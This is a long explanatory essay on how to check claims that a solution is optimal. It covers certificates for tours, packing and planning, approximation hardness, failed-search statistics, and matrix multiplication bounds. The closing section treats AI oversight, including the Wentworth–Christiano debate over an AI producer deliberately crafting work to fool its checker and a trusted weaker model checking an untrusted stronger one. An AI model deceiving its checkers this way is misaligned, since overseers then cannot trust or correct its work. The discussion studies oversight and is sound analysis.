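The log can grow exponentially with the number of items. Suppose there are 101 items, each of weight 2 and value 2, and the weight limit is 101. The best packing holds 50 items and is worth 100, but if items could be cut, the bag could be filled completely, which gives an upper bound of 101. The bound stays at 101 as long as the search has packed fewer than 50 items and left out fewer than 51, because the remaining items could still fill the remaining room if cut. The search must therefore make at least 50 yes-or-no decisions before it can close any case, so there are at least 2⁵⁰ final cases,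 about a million billion. With 1,001 items and a limit of 1,001, there are at least 2⁵⁰⁰.

The claim has a one-line proof. Under the weight limit, twice the number of items is at most 101, so the number of items is at most 50.5, which rounds down to 50 items, worth 100. This dividing and rounding is called Chvátal–Gomory rounding. Solvers use it and similar rules to derive new inequalities, called cuts, that tighten the bounds before and during the search. The length of a log therefore depends on which rules the proof format allows, but if NP ≠ coNP, some logs will be long in any format that can be checked quickly.

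### A tour through 85,900 cities

Optimality proofs for tours go back to 1954, when Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson published a tour of 49 American cities with dual values that proved it optimal, which a reader could check by hand. The record solution had 2,392 cities in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006, according to a list at the University of Waterloo.

The 2006 problem is the largest in TSPLIB, a public collection of test problems. A heuristic program called LKH was the first to find a tour of the optimal length, 142,382,641. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) published the data and a program for checking that a tour of this length is optimal.

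| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Checking the tour and its length | One addition for each of 85,900 distances |
| Finding the proof of optimality | More than 136 years of processor time |
| Checking the proof of optimality | 568.9 hours of processor time, about 24 days |

The certificate is a 32.2-megabyte file containing the tour, a branch-and-bound tree, and dual values for each final case. Each split in the tree picks a set of cities and divides the tours into those that cross the set's boundary exactly twice and those that cross it at least four times. These two cases cover every tour because a tour has to leave the set as often as it enters. Since all distances are whole numbers, the proof is complete once every final case has a lower bound above 142,382,640.

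Linear-programming software rounds its numbers, so the prices it returns may fall slightly short of the conditions for a valid bound. Applegate and colleagues correct this by adding an extra price for each road and raising it until every condition holds, like the extra 1.2 for A in the packing example. The correction makes the bound valid but slightly weaker. The checking program has 6,646 lines and needs no linear-programming software.

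Almost all of the checking time, 568.5 hours, went into 826 of the 18,312 inequalities behind the bounds. These matched no known pattern, so the checker had to confirm each by solving a smaller tour problem. Checking the bounds for all the final cases took only 69.9 seconds. Storing proofs for more of the inequalities would have made the check much shorter, but Applegate and colleagues note that this would have made the file much larger.

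### Proof logs from general solvers

Most people who need a good plan use a general-purpose solver. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* (2023) argues that verifying such a solver's code is prohibitively difficult, and that it is more practical for the solver to output a proof with each result. In this approach, called proof logging, the solver records each inequality it derives and the reason for it, and an independent checker replays the steps.

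VeriPB is a widely used proof format for problems whose unknowns are all 0 or 1. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes its basic rules. A proof may use the fact that an unknown is never negative, add multiples of inequalities it already has, and divide an inequality by a whole number and round. The price argument for packing needs only the addition rule, and the division rule handles the 101 equal items. Other rules allow steps that remove some solutions but keep at least one optimal solution.

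Ordinary solvers also make arithmetic errors. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) that most integer-programming solvers use rounded arithmetic by default, so they don't guarantee that their answers are optimal. Solvers with exact arithmetic exist, but Ihalainen and colleagues cite a comparison in which one was 8.1 times slower than its ordinary counterpart.

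Eifler and Gleixner (2023), in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, measured how much certificates slow down an exact solver. On 49 standard test problems, writing the certificates increased the average solving time from 621.5 to 914.4 seconds. Checking them brought the total to 980.2 seconds, an overhead of 57.7%. Compared with an ordinary solver, getting a certified answer takes more like ten times as long, because exact arithmetic is itself slow. The solver could finish all of these problems within two hours, so the figures do not cover much longer searches.

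A solver simplifies a problem before starting its search, and Eifler and Gleixner's certificates in this experiment covered only the simplified version. They also checked that the final solution was correct for the original problem, but the certificate would still have passed if the simplification had wrongly removed a better solution. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) presents a way to certify the simplification too, for problems whose unknowns are all 0 or 1. Logging the proof slowed the simplification by less than 6% in every test set.

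Such certificates are now available in standard software. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a release of a widely used solver, reports that logging and checking certificates take no longer than solving the problem. The solver's users can choose a formally verified checker.

The time needed to check a proof depends on the checker. *PBLean* (2026) describes a tool that turns VeriPB proofs into theorems in Lean, a system for formal mathematics, so that other proofs can build on them. On one test problem this took about 200 seconds, while a standalone verified checker took less than one second.

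#### Plans made of actions

In planning, a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A program can easily check that it works by simulating the actions and adding up their costs. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that no plan with a lower total cost exists.

Suppose a robot has to travel from position 0 to position 10 on a track, and each move advances it by at most 2. A plan with five moves works. To show that no shorter plan does, the certificate can include the condition "the position is at most twice the number of moves so far". This is true at the start, and every move keeps it true, because a move adds at most 2 to the position and exactly 1 to the number of moves. Reaching position 10 therefore takes at least five moves. The checker examines the start, each type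 of move and the goal, but no individual plans.

Dold and colleagues express such conditions as VeriPB-style inequalities and show how A*, a standard search method, can produce the proofs with what they call modest overhead. A 2023 method needed an exponentially larger version of the task. The new checker runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the task and the certificate, but the certificate can be very large, so checking can still take a long time.

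#### Circuits that nobody can shorten

*The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026), a preprint written with the help of a language model, reports proof sizes for the task of computing several sums of yes-or-no inputs with as few XOR gates as possible. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) A program can check that such a circuit is correct without trying every input, by tracking which inputs each gate combines. This makes the claim that a circuit is the smallest easier to handle than it is for circuits in general. Pandey translated "a circuit with one gate fewer exists" into a logical formula and had a solver prove that nothing satisfies it.

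Pandey's project had 121 optimality results that depended on trusting the solver. A simple counting argument settled 10 of them, and an independent checker accepted proofs for the other 111. The median proof was 1.06 megabytes, and checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check. All the circuits were small, with between 6 and 9 inputs. Pandey's solver could not settle the cases with 11 inputs, and practitioners want circuits with 32 or more.

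One of these is part of the AES encryption standard. Since 2001, researchers have reduced its smallest known circuit from 108 gates to 88. According to Pandey, no one has published a lower bound for it, and simple counting gives only 32. The 2026 note that announced the 88-gate circuit credits AI models with helping to find it, but does not claim that the circuit is optimal. Someone given this circuit can confirm that it works and uses fewer gates than earlier ones, but cannot tell whether 87 gates, or 50, would be enough. The search for faster matrix multiplication is in a similar position, as "Searching for something better, and what failure to find it shows" describes.

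### Accepting a gap

If a proof of optimality is too expensive, a bound can still limit how much better another solution could be. For a solution x and a proved upper bound U,

optimality gap = U − v(x), and relative gap = (U − v(x)) / U.

For B+C with the bound of 19.2, the gap is 1.2, or 6.25% of the bound. Some software divides by the value of the solution instead, which gives 6.7%, so asking for the solution's value and the bound is safer than asking for a percentage. When the aim is to minimize a cost or a length, the gap is the value of the solution minus a lower bound.

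A gap can come from a poor solution or a weak bound, and its size does not show which. A+D is optimal but has a gap of 0.2 before rounding. For the AES circuit, the gap between 88 and 32 gates exists mostly because no one has proved a stronger lower bound.

For the tour through 85,900 cities, the inequalities gave a lower bound of 142,381,678.19 before any splitting into cases. The gap between this bound and the tour's length was about 963, or 0.0007% of the length, which is negligible for planning a real journey. A small gap often takes much less work to find than a complete proof, but the bound still needs checking. Here, a checker who accepted the gap and skipped the final cases would save only about a minute, because the bound depends on the same inequalities that took 568.5 hours to confirm.

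### When even the gap is hard to prove

For packing, a checker can achieve any percentage gap above zero in polynomial time. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to fit by itself, and the most valuable is worth M. The checker rounds every value down to a multiple of M/10,000. No item loses more than M/10,000, so no packing loses more than M/100, which is at most 1% of the best packing's value. The rounded values add up to at most a million units of M/10,000, so the checker can tabulate the lightest way to reach each total in about a hundred million steps. This gives a packing and a bound within 1% of each other, even if the original values have fifty digits.

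Many other problems allow no such method unless P = NP. The main tool for proving this is the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which several groups of computer scientists proved in the early 1990s. By this theorem, every NP question has a certificate format that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of symbols at random places. Some certificate always passes if the answer is "yes", and every certificate fails at least half the time if the answer is "no".

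The PCP theorem makes certificates for "yes" answers quick to spot-check, but it provides no certificates for "no" answers. Its main consequence for optimization is that some optimal values are hard even to estimate. Each set of places in a certificate that the verifier might read imposes a small requirement on the symbols there. If the answer is "yes", some certificate meets all the requirements, and if it is "no", none meets more than half. So anyone who could reliably estimate, even roughly, the largest number of requirements that a certificate can meet could answer every NP question.

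Håstad later proved a sharper result for the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula, where each clause has three different variables, as in "x or y or not z". Only one of the eight ways to set a clause's variables makes it false, so random settings satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, and a simple procedure always finds a setting that does at least this well. Håstad showed how to translate any NP question into such a formula. If the answer is "yes", some setting satisfies every clause. If it is "no", no setting satisfies more than seven-eighths of them plus a margin that can be made as small as desired.

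With a margin of 0.1% and a question whose answer is "no", the simple procedure satisfies at least 7,000 of every 8,000 clauses, and no setting satisfies more than 7,008, so the solution is at most 8 short of the best. But a short proof of any bound below 8,000 would also be a short proof that the answer is "no". If NP ≠ coNP, infinitely many of these formulas have no such proof, in any format, and the only upper bound with a short proof is the total number of clauses. A short proof can then show only that the solution is within about 1,000 of the best per 8,000 clauses, although it is actually within 8.

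Like coNP-completeness, this is a worst-case result, so it is still worth looking for a short proof of a good bound for a particular formula.

### What to ask the supplier for

Someone who receives a solution can decide what to ask for in this order.

1. **Ask for the exact problem that the supplier solved**, with every requirement and the measure of value written out, and compare it with the real task. A certificate covers only the problem as written. *RPX* (2026), which describes certificates for integer programs that AI agents have reformulated, states that the translation from ordinary language needs separate validation.
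2. **Ask for the solution itself**, and check its correctness and value. A reported value or the status "optimal" is not enough.
3. **If the problem is a linear program, a matching or another type with a known duality, ask for the prices or labels that prove the solution optimal.** They are quick to check, and the solver can usually produce them at little extra cost.
4. **For other problems, decide how large a shortfall would matter, then ask for a bound and its proof.** If the gap is smaller than that shortfall, there is no need to ask for more. The solution is within that distance of the best, and the claim should say so.
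5. **If the gap is too large, or the claim has to be exact, ask for a longer search with a proof log**, and run a checker that the supplier did not write. If the problem is too large for this, ask for a tighter bound.
6. **If the supplier has no bound, claim only that the solution is correct and has a certain value**, or that it beats particular rivals.

An AI system's written explanation of why no better solution exists does not replace a certificate unless a checker can confirm every step. In Pandey's project, a clear and confident argument about how one cipher uses its matrix was wrong, and a numerical test exposed the error. It is better to ask the system for a multiplier like the 1.8 in the packing example, because a bad multiplier only weakens the bound.

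## Searching for something better, and what failure to find it shows

Without a useful bound, the remaining way to test whether a solution is optimal is to look for a better one. Someone who has the 88-gate AES circuit, for example, can spend a year trying to build one with 87 gates. Finding one would prove that the 88-gate circuit is not optimal. A failed search is harder to interpret, and its value as evidence depends on how the candidates were chosen.

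### What a run of failures measures

The simplest search draws candidates independently from a fixed source, such as a random generator or an AI model that receives the same prompt each time. Let p be the share of the source's output that is correct and better than the current solution. The chance that n draws all fail to find a better solution is (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred failures in a row would be surprising if p were 5%, when their probability is only 0.6%, but not if p were 1%, when it is 37%.

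A common convention is to rule out every p that makes the observed run of failures less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the sampling rule. If n independent draws contain nothing better than the candidate, then with 95% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A checker who always uses this rule will state too low a limit at most 5% of the time. The rule also works if the solution in hand is the best of the n draws, since the share of better solutions can exceed p only if every draw missed the top fraction p of the source.

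| Draws, none better | Limit on the share of better solutions | 3/n | Chance that the next draw beats the best of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 0.10% |

The last column follows from symmetry. Among n + 1 independent draws without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the newest one beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, another n draws have an even chance of producing a new best. Ties lower both probabilities. (Whether an even chance is worth the cost of doubling a search is a question for "Judging a plan whose value has no agreed measure".)

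The rule of three limits how common better solutions are, but not how much better they are. If 100 random codes fail to open a safe, the share of codes that open it is probably below 3%, but a single working code would still give access to everything inside. A small share can also be a huge number of solutions. With 100 items to take or leave, there are about 10³⁰ possible selections, so even if a billion random draws found nothing better, about 3 × 10²¹ better selections could remain.

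The rule also gives no information about solutions that the source never produces. Suppose an AI system packs the four-item bag but always leaves out D, the item with the lowest value per unit of weight. Its best possible packing is then B+C, worth 18. A million draws would correctly support the conclusion that almost none of its output beats B+C, even though A+D is worth 19. A generator that picks uniformly at random from the nine packings that fit would produce A+D once in nine draws on average, and 26 draws would have a 95% chance of including it. A second source that works differently can therefore be more informative than a thousand more draws from the first.

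The draws have to be independent as well. If a model writes 100 plans in one conversation, each plan can depend on the earlier ones, and the 100 plans may amount to only a few real attempts. Most serious search methods are dependent by design, because they improve on the best candidates found so far. The rule can still apply to complete runs. If 20 separate runs of such a method, each with its own random start, all fail to beat the candidate, then with 95% confidence another run would succeed at most 14% of the time. (Picking the best of several model outputs raises a different problem, which "Whether AI models that check correctness well can also check optimality" takes up.)

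### Confirming that a prediction rule is nearly the best

In machine learning, even the value of a solution must be estimated from a sample. A hypothesis is a rule that predicts a label, such as whether a borrower will repay, and its value depends on its error rate on new cases. About 740 random labelled examples are enough to measure the error rate of any fixed hypothesis to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But this measurement does not show whether another hypothesis would do better. If the agreed class is known to contain a perfect hypothesis, the best error rate is zero, so the measured error rate also estimates how far the hypothesis is from the best. With noisy labels, an error rate of 20% could be the best possible or far from it.

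Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff addressed this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits them with starting the study of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. In this setting, a verifier with some data of its own exchanges messages with a prover who has more data or computing power and may lie. If the prover is honest, the verifier must very probably end up with a nearly optimal hypothesis. Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier must have only a very small chance of accepting one that is not nearly optimal.

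A made-up example shows how a prover can help. A lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and a consultant recommends a cutoff that is wrong for 12% of applicants. The consultant also reports that 10% of all applicants score below 40 and repay, while 10% score 60 or more and default. Any cutoff of 40 or higher wrongly rejects the first group, and any lower cutoff wrongly approves the second. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 10% of applicants, and the recommended one is at most 2 percentage points worse than the best. To check this, the lender only has to measure the three percentages on a random sample. As with the price in the packing example, choosing the two scores badly only weakens the bound.

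Verification takes less data than learning when there are many such decisions. Suppose the lender has d branches, each with its own cutoff. Learning all the cutoffs takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, because each branch needs its own data. The consultant can instead name two scores for each branch and state the sizes of the two groups. Testing whether a sample matches a fully stated distribution over d categories takes only about √d examples. For a class of this kind, Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that verification needs on the order of √d examples and learning on the order of d, leaving aside logarithmic factors and the accuracy required. With 10,000 branches, verification needs some multiple of 100 examples, while learning needs some multiple of 10,000.

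Pairs of scores can be used to show only that a cutoff's error rate is within about a factor of two of the best possible. For example, if repayment were a coin toss unrelated to the score, every cutoff would be wrong for half of the applicants, but no pair of scores could prove a lower bound on the error rate above a quarter.

Goldwasser and her co-authors also found a family of functions for which the verifier needs only random examples, although the prover must choose which inputs to see labelled. But they constructed another class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning, so an untrusted helper does not always save data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to testing whether data come from a stated distribution, and treats separately the case where the verifier already knows how the inputs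 are distributed. Before relying on a supplier's help, a checker therefore needs to know which class of hypotheses the supplier's answer is supposed to be the best of, and whether a protocol exists for verifying that with less data than learning would take.

### Counting multiplications

Matrix multiplication has the longest record of people and machines looking for better solutions. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so it can be applied again inside each block. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

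Correctness here is a claim about every pair of matrices, but simple algebra can check it. If the two matrices have entries aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, the top-right entry of the result should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method obtains it by adding two of its seven products, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Multiplying these out and adding them cancels the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves the required sum. In general, an algorithm of this type for n×n matrices is correct exactly when its coefficients satisfy n⁶ equations, called the Brent equations. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) uses them to define a valid scheme. There are 64 equations for 2×2 matrices, 729 for 3×3 and 4,096 for 4×4, and a computer can check any of these sets immediately.

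Winograd and, independently, Hopcroft and Kerr proved in 1971 that multiplying 2×2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications. For 3×3 matrices, Laderman found an algorithm with 23 multiplications in 1976, and nobody has found one with 22 that works on blocks. The best lower bound was 19 for more than two decades. Rudich and Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, observe that earlier solvers were good at finding such algorithms, but that proving none exists is much harder.

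The searches had meanwhile found many algorithms that use 23 multiplications. Perminov published 62,029 essentially different ones and counted at least 78,634 when combined with an earlier collection. Some came from random walks that repeatedly change two products while keeping the whole algorithm correct. A walk can reach an algorithm where no such change is possible, and it must then add a multiplication to continue. A walk might never reach an algorithm with 22 multiplications even if one existed, so these results could not settle whether 23 was the minimum.

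In October 2026, Tomar proved in *The rank of 3×3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* that 22 products are not enough to multiply two 3×3 matrices, at least for algorithms with whole-number coefficients. The proof uses arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. It assumes that an algorithm with 22 products exists and rules it out in three stages.

1. If certain combinations of the first matrix's entries are required to be zero, every product that uses one of those combinations disappears. The remaining products still have to solve the restricted problem. If that problem needs 20 multiplications, at most two products can have disappeared. A table of 496 types of restriction, which Wang had introduced in March, gives many limits of this kind.
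2. A computer lists every set of 22 first factors that respects the limits, treating sets as the same if a symmetry turns one into the other. There are 75,327,600 of them.
3. For each set, an exact search tries to fill in the rest of the algorithm, and it fails every time.

The program writes certificates for these steps, and Lean checks them. Any algorithm with whole-number coefficients stays correct if each even coefficient becomes 0 and each odd one becomes 1, so 23 is also the minimum for whole numbers. Fractions such as ½ are neither even nor odd, so the proof does not cover them, and the minimum with fractions allowed is still unknown. Tomar gives the range as 19 to 23, and Perminov, writing in November, gives 21 to 23.

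Rudich and Rousseau had reached 22 shortly before Tomar reached 23. Their Lean proof has about a million lines, but an auditor needs to read only the 1,000 or so that define the terms and state the claims. Anthropic's Claude wrote the search code and the rest of the proof, which can safely go unread because Lean checks every step.

The minimum also depends on what counts as a correct algorithm. Rudich and Rousseau mention a 3×3 method with 21 multiplications, but it relies on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but not of blocks, so it can't be applied recursively. An algorithm can also be optimal by one measure while people are still improving it by another. Laderman's original method uses 98 additions. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) lists the records for other methods with 23 multiplications, which fell from 60 additions in August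 2025 to 51 in September 2026, although the last two records depend on first rewriting the matrices in different coordinates.

### AlphaEvolve and a record that fell

For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. This count stood for 56 years, except in binary arithmetic, where Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor beat it. In May 2025, DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes. According to the announcement, as quoted in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. A member of the chat confirmed the new formula with ordinary algebra software.

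Before 2025, the evidence from failed searches was similar for 3×3 and 4×4 matrices. Nobody had beaten 23 multiplications for 3×3 since 1976, or 49 for 4×4 with ordinary numbers since 1969. The 3×3 record turned out to be the minimum for whole-number coefficients, but the 4×4 record was not the minimum, so the age of a record gave little indication of whether it would last.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14. For the other two, it failed to find a result that was already known. A checker can estimate how often a search misses in this way by first running it on similar problems whose best solutions are known. The search's failure to improve on a new solution is weak evidence of optimality if it often misses those known solutions, and stronger evidence if it finds nearly all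 of them, provided that the new problem really is similar.

Other researchers soon extended the 4×4 result. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had a version with 204 other operations that works in any number system where 2 has an inverse. All these versions still use 48 multiplications. Bläser's general formula, quoted in *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026), shows that at least 33 are necessary, which is far below 48.

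AI systems have begun to help with lower bounds too. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) proves bounds for some rectangular matrices. It shows that multiplying a 3×2 matrix by a 2×6 one takes at least 30 multiplications. Hopcroft and Kerr had already found a method that uses 30, so their method is optimal.

### A method that stopped improving

For very large matrices, researchers study the exponent ω, the smallest number such that multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Strassen's method gives an exponent of 2.807, and using AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications recursively gives about 2.792. Theoretical methods that are impractical on real computers had reached about 2.371 by 2026. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) traces the earlier record to a technique called the laser method. Improvements from that technique had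 become tiny, which might have suggested that the true value of ω was close.

On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave a simplified proof, with a Lean formalization, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. Their version of the new idea needs only a short calculation on an object Strassen studied in 1987 to give 2.3212, which is better than any bound from decades of work with the laser method. The small improvements had shown that the laser method was near its limit, and a different method then went well below that limit.

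Doğan and colleagues report that Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam then proved that the rules used in the new argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. The proof shows more than a failed search would, because it covers everything those rules can produce, but another method could still do better.

On November 24, OpenAI published a paper arguing that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. In outline, a faster method would allow circuits that check lists for repeated entries to be compressed more than a lower bound on those circuits permits. If the proof is right, ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the accompanying Lean proof covers only circuits without division, and nobody had announced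 an independent check when the paper appeared.

Researchers have reasons for caution. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that ω is 2, which would contradict the new lower bound. Xataka notes that OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October because of a sign error. The argument also has unusually large consequences. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed it contained a lower bound for logic circuits of a kind experts had sought for decades. As of early December 2026, the upper bound of 9/4 has independent proofs, but the claim that it is optimal still needs a full check.

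### Shorter sorting programs

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) shows how a claim of optimality based on a search can go wrong. AlphaDev learned by trial and error to write short routines in assembly language, a processor's basic instructions, and was rewarded for routines that were correct and fast. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version it was compared with. Checking that such a routine is correct is easy. It only compares and moves numbers, so its behavior depends only on their order, and three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties.

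The AlphaDev paper also said a brute-force search had proved that no program for this task is shorter than 17 instructions. Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, along with a simple C/C++ version that runs faster than AlphaDev's. Even a flawless brute-force search can rule out only programs made from the instructions it tries. Anyone who claims that a program is the shortest should therefore list the permitted instructions and provide a record of the search that others can check.

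Sorting networks, which are simpler than assembly programs, have a proof of this kind. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. To check that a network sorts any nine numbers, it is enough to test it on the 512 sequences of nine zeros and ones. The smallest such network has 25 comparators. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) describes the proof that 24 are not enough, which took more than ten years of computing time on a parallel cluster. A program built networks one comparator at a time, discarded any that another network could replace without loss, and logged these steps. A formally verified checker confirmed the whole proof in about a week.

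## Whether AI models that check correctness well can also check optimality

Few solutions come with a proof log like the one for the 25-comparator network. Without one, a person may ask an AI model to check the solution, hoping that checking a solution is easier than producing one. For example, a completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve. If most work is like this, people can supervise AI systems that do the work better than they could, and they can use a trusted weaker model to check an untrusted stronger one.

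### Halting programs and piles of sand

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this hope is based on a misreading of the P versus NP problem. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The belief that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that checking is easier than producing where checking is easy, but people take it to mean that checking is easier in general.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but checking whether a given program halts can be far harder. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program halts, because nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that there is no such number. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure gives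 the right answer for every program. If there were one, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of the answer, making the answer wrong.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work don't have to accept whatever they receive. A customer who asks for a halting program and gets the one about primes can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and getting one that is 6.000001 inches tall. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

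Wentworth answered that a producer who wants to deceive will try to make work that fools the checker. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but he thought delegation requires only that a checker have a meaningful chance of catching a flaw and that whoever finds one can demonstrate it. A reader can easily overlook a security hole, for example, but someone who has found one can prove it by breaking in. AI systems could therefore search each other's work for flaws, and people could confirm the flaws they find.

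Wentworth and Christiano did not settle whether people can always confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Wentworth argued that juries are unreliable even though a lawyer on each side points out the other's errors. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for deceptive code and found the tricks easy to recognize once explained. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since people would rarely notice the cases that do fool them.

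### What this means for "nothing better exists"

Wentworth's objection applies directly to optimality, because optimality is a claim about every alternative, and a problem's being in NP does not make such claims easy to check. Finding an optimal solution can also take much less computation than checking that it is optimal, as with the tour through 85,900 cities. The halting example is more extreme, because no procedure settles halting in general, whereas a checker with enough computing power can always solve a packing problem again and compare the values. Checking optimality is therefore never much harder than finding an optimal solution by a method that guarantees one, but it can be much harder than finding one by luck or by a heuristic without that guarantee.

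Errors about optimality can be demonstrated, as Christiano requires. Anyone who has the better packing, A+D, can show that B+C is not optimal. But finding a better packing can, in general, be as hard as the original task, and a second AI model with the same tendencies as the first may well miss it too.

Sending work back until it is easy to check is also less useful for optimality than for correctness. Infinitely many programs halt, so a producer can choose one that obviously does. But a packing problem has a fixed best value, and if NP ≠ coNP, some optimal packings have no short proof of optimality. A customer who insists on an obviously optimal packing may therefore be asking for something that does not exist. The customer can instead ask for a weaker claim, such as a packing with a proof that it is within 1% of the best. A producer can always supply this for packing, but not for every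 problem.

The chance of catching an error depends on how often the task is repeated. Suppose a supplier packs 1,000 bags and 50 of the packings are not optimal. A customer who re-solves the packing problem for 50 randomly chosen bags has about a 93% chance of finding at least one that is not optimal. That may be enough to keep the supplier careful. But the customer knows little about any one of the other 950 bags, and someone with a single plan to check cannot use this method.

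### When checking costs more than proposing

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how hard various tasks are to do with how hard the results are to check. Sudoku and building a large website are much easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work either way. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A claim of optimality can be like the diet, in that it is easy to add "and this is the shortest route" to an answer but hard to check whether it is true.

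Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. For instance, anyone with an answer key can check the final answer to a competition problem. The answer key for an optimization problem is its best possible value. Once a solver has proved that the best packing is worth 19, anyone can grade another packing by checking that it fits and comparing its value with 19. But this helps only with problems that someone has already solved to optimality.

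Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast, accurate and possible in bulk, and solutions are easy to rank. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can confirm that the 11 fit, measure the outer hexagon, and rank any two arrangements. None of this requires knowing how small the outer hexagon can be. If the law is right, AI systems should get better at finding small hexagons, but the law gives no reason to expect that they will be able to determine when they have found the smallest.

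### Measuring what a checker adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the difference between producing and checking into a number. Let f be the model that produces answers and g the model that checks them. Each answer has a true score u, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and J is the average true score. The checker gives each answer its own score û_g, and a rule w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The generation–verification gap is

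gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where f[w(û_g)] stands for the producer's answers after this weighting. In other words, the gap is the improvement that comes from filtering the answers.

Their example is a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers give the right amount, $10, so the accuracy is 60%. The checker keeps two of the right answers and one wrong one, which raises the accuracy to 66.7%. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, even though the checker also discarded a right answer. (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on fine-tuning, uses the same term for problems where a checker is simpler to learn than a producer.)

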